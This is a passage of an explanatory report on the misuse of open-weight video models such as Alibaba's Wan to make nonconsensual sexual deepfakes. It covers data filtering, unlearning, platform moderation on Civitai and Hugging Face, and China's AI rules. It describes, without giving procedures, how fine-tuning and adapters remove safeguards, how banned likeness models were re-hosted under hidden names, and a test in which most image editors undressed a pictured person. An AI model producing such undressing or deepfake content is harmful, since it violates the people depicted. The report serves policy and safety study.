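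That is an inference, because the team published no test of it. It would also matter mainly for text-to-video, since someone can animate a photograph of a classmate even if Wan can't match the classmate's name to a face.

### Would better filtering have worked?

Kamachee and colleagues think stricter filtering of training data would have helped, and their main evidence comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the 1.x versions on web images that included a lot of pornography, but filtered adult content out of the data for version 2.0. On Civitai, three searches for explicit images returned at least 179,345 results for 1.x and 128 for 2.x.

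However, 2.x was unpopular for other purposes too. The researchers also counted fine-tuned models on Civitai, and their ratios imply roughly how many of these were not explicit:

| | Explicit fine-tunes | Other fine-tunes (implied) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | about 75,700 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | about 930 | 0.20 |

Version 2.x had 199 times fewer explicit fine-tunes and about 81 times fewer non-explicit ones, so explicit fine-tunes became only about two and a half times rarer relative to the others.

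The effect of filtering could be larger than that. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't make explicit images. If so, filtering caused some of the general unpopularity. But another complained that 2.0 was also poor at celebrities and artists, so people had other reasons to stay with the old version. The comparison suggests that filtering helps, but it can't show how much.

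In a more controlled test, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*) trained image models from scratch with and without pictures of children, using a picture of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. The best of more than 20 detection methods found only 94% of the children in the data. Users of the filtered models were highly likely to get the stand-in picture within 12 prompts. Fine-tuning on pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection, and it could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. The researchers concluded that current methods of filtering children out of training data give open-weight models no protection. They also note that others have shown Stable Diffusion 2.x could still produce explicit images.

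The experiment concerned children, not explicit material, and used small image models, not a large video model, so it doesn't settle what a strict filter would have done for Wan. Alibaba filtered its data to some extent, but people still used Wan to make pornography. Either the filter was weak or adapters supplied what it had removed, and outsiders can't tell which without details from Alibaba.

Another approach is "unlearning", in which a developer trains a finished model to lose an ability. With most methods, a little fine-tuning brings the ability back. Kamachee and colleagues cite a newer method that made image models resist up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit material while still allowing them to learn harmless subjects. That would slow down a casual user, but a determined one could presumably continue past 2,500 steps.

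### Do safeguards matter once the weights are out?

Alibaba can't recall the weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2. Even if its next open model had strong safeguards, people who wanted explicit video could keep using the old models or switch to a less careful company's model, so one could conclude that safeguards are now pointless.

Kamachee and colleagues disagree, arguing that safeguards reduce harm by making misuse harder, even if some people get around them. Many of those who make nonconsensual images are teenagers, and the extra work will put some of them off. They compare this to online piracy, where legal sales rose by 11 to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies, although the copies were still available. Kamachee and colleagues also argue that the first widely available models shape the tools and habits that form around them.

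The piracy comparison is better evidence for moderation by platforms than for safeguards inside a model. A search engine can keep removing links, but once a skilled user has undone a model's safeguards, everyone else can download the result. Beginners may not need to, because on the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, people without the skills posted a photograph and waited for someone else to make the video. A small group did much of this work, and its most prolific member produced 780 images and videos.

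The case for safeguards in newer models seems stronger. The Telegram user who praised Wan was ready to leave HunyuanVideo after less than three months because Wan's movement was better. If each better model resisted misuse, people like that would have to either work around its safeguards or keep using an older model whose videos looked worse by comparison every year.

Kamachee and colleagues, who don't argue against open weights as such, think that open models spread power over AI more widely and let outsiders do safety research, and that powerful ones are probably inevitable. Outside researchers have already built on Wan in ways they couldn't have with a closed model.

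Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent misuse by itself. 404 Media investigated nonconsensual AI video and found that most of the clips came from mainstream tools, many of which lacked basic guardrails. From late December 2025, people misused the image editor in Grok, the hosted model of Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. But because xAI hosts Grok, it could still restrict the model for all users.

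### What the distribution platforms did

Distribution platforms can't recall copies either, but they can make models and adapters harder to find. In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would have to pause card payments, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, it banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses, citing pressure from payment processors and new regulations in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

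Users then organised to save the banned models. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face, under names that hid their purpose. These were image models, mostly of female celebrities. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, so the copies on Hugging Face amounted to about a tenth of that number, though others may have survived elsewhere. Cui and colleagues found that one archive supplied nearly all the explicit fine-tunes shared on the forum they studied. The original platforms had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but users could still download them.

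Civitai's ban on likenesses probably limited deepfake video less than it limited deepfake pictures, because Wan can take a face from a photograph and doesn't need a separate model trained on it. Adapters that add sexual actions matter more for making deepfake video this way, and a ban on likenesses doesn't cover them.

In July 2026, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined Spaces, the Hugging Face pages where visitors can run a model in their browser. The researchers used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's request. The researchers then gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and asked them to make the person topless, and seven did so. Google's Gemini and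 OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. They collected 1,081 different requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, that person was a minor.

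These findings are about image editors, and Bouchaud and Semenzin don't mention Wan. But the findings do show a gap that Hugging Face could close more easily than it could control downloads, because Spaces run on its own infrastructure, where it could check inputs and outputs. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce nonconsensual intimate images. AI Forensics ran the prototype on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could produce them.

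## Do China's rules on generative AI cover the downloadable models?

China's rules on generative AI mostly don't cover the downloadable models. They apply to companies that use AI to generate text, pictures or video for the public. That includes Wan's own website, but probably not the publication of its weights, and the rules don't cover someone in another country who runs a copy at home. They still affect the downloadable models indirectly, because a Chinese business that runs Wan for its customers has to follow them, and Chinese platforms have to label AI videos that people post.

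### What the rules ask of a provider

China's deep synthesis provisions, which regulate AI-generated media, took effect on 10 January 2023, before Alibaba launched its image service that July. "Deep synthesis" is a legal term for using AI and similar technology to create or alter text, sound, pictures, video or virtual scenes. According to AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), a translation in an online archive of AI laws, companies that offer such services must verify users' identities, for example through a phone number, and review both what users submit and what the model produces. When they find illegal material, they must report it and act against the user, with measures that range from a warning to closing the account.

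Article 14 matters most for deepfakes. If a service can edit faces or voices, the company must prompt users to notify the person being edited and get their consent. Animating a photograph of somebody probably counts, since the definition of deep synthesis includes manipulating faces and gestures. But the article doesn't require the company to check that the person agreed, so a user can ignore the prompt.

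Companies must also assess the security of tools that generate or edit faces or voices, either themselves or by hiring a professional body. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its operator must register it with the authorities, a process called filing.

Regulators then issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services on 10 July 2023, three days after Alibaba unveiled the image service, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Alibaba therefore launched the service under the deep synthesis provisions and had about five weeks to prepare for the new rules, if a beta test for business customers counted as a service to the public.

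According to AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers are responsible for generated content as its producers. The measures prohibit obscene content, among other things, and require providers to respect people's rights to their image, reputation and privacy. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and complete a filing.

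The Interim Measures also cover training. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Article 19 requires them to explain the sources of their training data to inspectors who ask, so Chinese regulators can demand far more information about Wan's data than Alibaba has published.

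Labelling rules became much more specific in 2025. On 14 March, four government agencies released measures that would take effect on 1 September, the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reported. By September, the weights of Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 were already public. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguishes a visible notice from a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. The hidden label must identify the content as AI-generated and include the provider's name or code and a reference number.

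A mandatory national standard specifies the labels. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a video must start with text at the edge or corner of the frame stating that AI generated it. The text's height must be at least 5% of the frame's shorter side, and it must stay on screen for at least two seconds. On a five-second 1280×720 Wan clip, the text would be at least 36 pixels tall and visible for about 40% of the video. The name of the metadata field must include "AIGC" (AI-generated content). Providers may also choose to add an invisible watermark to the picture.

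A provider may supply a video without the visible notice if the customer asks for it and the service agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep records for at least six months. A film studio can therefore legally buy footage without the notice from a hosted Wan service, but the exception doesn't cover metadata, so the file should still contain the hidden label.

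The main legal change of 2026 was an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, one of the laws that determine penalties under the Interim Measures, which took effect on 1 January. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), the law's new article on AI provides for state support for research, algorithms, training data and computing power. Jiang's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025) reports that the legislation is also meant to improve ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight. Neither account mentions a duty for companies that publish models.

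The amendment also raised the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its cybersecurity duties from 100,000 to 2 million yuan (about $286,000). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) gives a maximum of 10 million yuan, but according to the Library of Congress, that figure applies only to operators of critical infrastructure. Alibaba could easily afford either fine, but an order to suspend the service, which the Interim Measures also allow, would hurt it more.

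### Applying the rules to Wan

Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits them to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Under article 22, a provider can be an organisation or an individual and can offer the service through an API "and other means".

| Case | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
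|---|---|
| Alibaba's Wan website in China | Yes |
| A Chinese company that runs Wan for the public | Yes, to that company |
| The weights on ModelScope and Hugging Face | Probably not |
| A user abroad who runs an altered copy at home | No |

The rules clearly cover Alibaba's website, and they cover its API too. It is less clear whether they apply when Alibaba serves customers abroad. The Interim Measures shouldn't apply, because those customers aren't the public in mainland China. The deep synthesis provisions might apply if Alibaba runs the model in China. A translation by the law firm Sidley (2022) limits them to services "within the territory" of China, which could mean either where the company operates or where its customers are. AGORA's translation of the same article leaves out the territorial limit.

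A Chinese company that downloads Wan and lets the public generate videos with it becomes a provider, even though Alibaba trained the model. The company has to review requests, label the videos and, where required, file with the authorities.

The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) read the scope clause as excluding research and internal applications. An advertising agency whose staff make clips with Wan therefore wouldn't be a provider, but it would still have to declare the clips as AI-generated when it posted them online.

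The weights are the hardest case, and the rules allow two readings. On the narrower one, publishing weights isn't providing a generative service, because Alibaba supplies a file and the person who downloads it makes the video on their own computer. A publisher of weights also couldn't carry out many of the duties, such as reviewing prompts it never receives or labeling videos made on someone else's machine.

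The history of the labelling measures fits this reading. Conventus Law noted that the draft measures exempted companies that developed the technology but didn't offer related services to the public in China. The final measures omit that exemption, but they cover only providers already subject to the earlier rules, so the result is probably the same.

The broader reading relies on the words "and other means". Alibaba offers the models to everyone in China through ModelScope, which is arguably another means of providing a generative AI service. The deep synthesis provisions give this reading more support, because some of their duties apply to "technical supporters", meaning organisations or individuals that provide technical support for a deep synthesis service. If a Chinese video site runs on Wan, Alibaba has arguably supported it by supplying the model. Alibaba would then have to manage its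 training data properly and assess the security of a tool that generates faces, both of which it could do before publishing the weights.

The narrower reading seems right for labels and moderation, which require control over the running model. The broader one is more plausible for duties that a developer can carry out before release. But "technical support" could easily mean a continuing relationship, such as hosting or maintenance, and Alibaba has no such relationship with most people who download Wan.

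Alibaba can't use the research exemption to avoid the training rules for Wan 2.1, though, because it was already offering the model as a hosted service when it published the weights. The rules on lawful training data therefore applied to it as a provider. If the hosted and published versions came from the same training, those rules also covered how Alibaba trained the downloadable model, even if they don't cover what people do with it.

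ModelScope might have duties of its own. App stores and similar platforms must check the security assessments and filings of the deep synthesis services they distribute, but a set of weights isn't obviously an app. Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets regulators arrange technical measures against services based abroad, and these could include blocking access from China. If regulators treated Hugging Face as such a service and blocked it, people outside China could still download Wan from it.

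A user abroad who makes videos at home isn't serving the public in mainland China, even if they have modified the model. The amended Cybersecurity Law does extend to overseas activities that endanger China's cybersecurity, which could include hacking but almost certainly not making an explicit clip.

### Labels on videos from a downloaded copy

The labelling measures reach further than the other rules because they also apply when someone posts a video. Anyone who publishes an AI-generated video on a Chinese platform must declare it, even if they made it at home with downloaded weights. The platform must also add its own notice. If the metadata contains the hidden label, the platform marks the video as AI-generated. If only the uploader's declaration points to AI, it marks the video as possibly AI-generated. If it finds neither but detects other signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected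 of being AI-generated.

Alibaba can label every video made on its website, but someone who runs Wan at home can delete any code that adds a label. A platform where that person uploads a video then depends on their honesty or on its own ability to recognise AI video, which probably gets harder as the models improve. The measures also ban tools and services for maliciously removing labels, but that ban doesn't clearly cover a model that never adds one.

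Even a perfect label does little to help the victim of a sexual deepfake, because viewers who know the video is fake still see the victim's face in it.

### Official guidance on open models

Chinese officials have recognised the problem with open weights, so far mostly in guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, as containing the first authoritative Chinese discussion of it. The framework's drafters warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The only technical countermeasure they proposed was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from base models, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Alibaba was among the companies listed in the framework's acknowledgments.

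Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes two weaknesses of open models that apply to Wan. People may remove, weaken or bypass the models' safeguards, and developers can't update or repair every copy. The committee also criticises closed models for having opaque safety rules and being hard for outsiders to audit.

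Neither version is binding. In an interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick when supervising companies. The interviewer said it also sets out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with similar documents, and some labelling standards have already become binding.

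China could also restrict the release of open weights. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), thought the government might decide that the most advanced models were too dangerous to release. But he was talking about hacking and biological risks, so such a restriction might well not apply to video models.

### Enforcement

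Chinese regulators have mainly acted against apps and platforms. Mills reports that in April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration directed local authorities to sanction three apps, Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, for failing to meet the labelling requirements. The sanctions were warnings and orders to fix the problem. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that year's increase in enforcement partly to the labelling rules.

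In an earlier case that concerned deepfakes more directly, the regulator publicised action in September 2025 against a company in Zhejiang province whose app had a deepfake service. App stores had removed the app after it failed a security assessment, according to the AI-generated digest published with Caixin's *China Grapples With Its Own Epidemic of Deepfake Porn and Fraud* (2026).

The same digest reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, removed more than 380,000 videos in 2025 under its rules against obscenity and pornography. The figure doesn't separate AI videos from camera footage, or nonconsensual videos from others, so it doesn't show how much the platform did about sexual deepfakes. The problem is common in China, where more than 40% of respondents to a survey by the Internet Society of China reported harassment by deepfake pornography.

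Caixin also describes a gap in enforcement, in which safeguards apply mainly to major platforms and individual developers who use foreign open-source models escape them. A developer who runs Wan privately is just as hard to find, even though the model is Chinese.

The United States has targeted publication instead. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request. Because the offence is publication, it applies whether the video was made with a hosted service or a home copy of Wan. But the act puts no duties on companies that release models, so it wouldn't have required Alibaba to add safeguards before publishing the weights.
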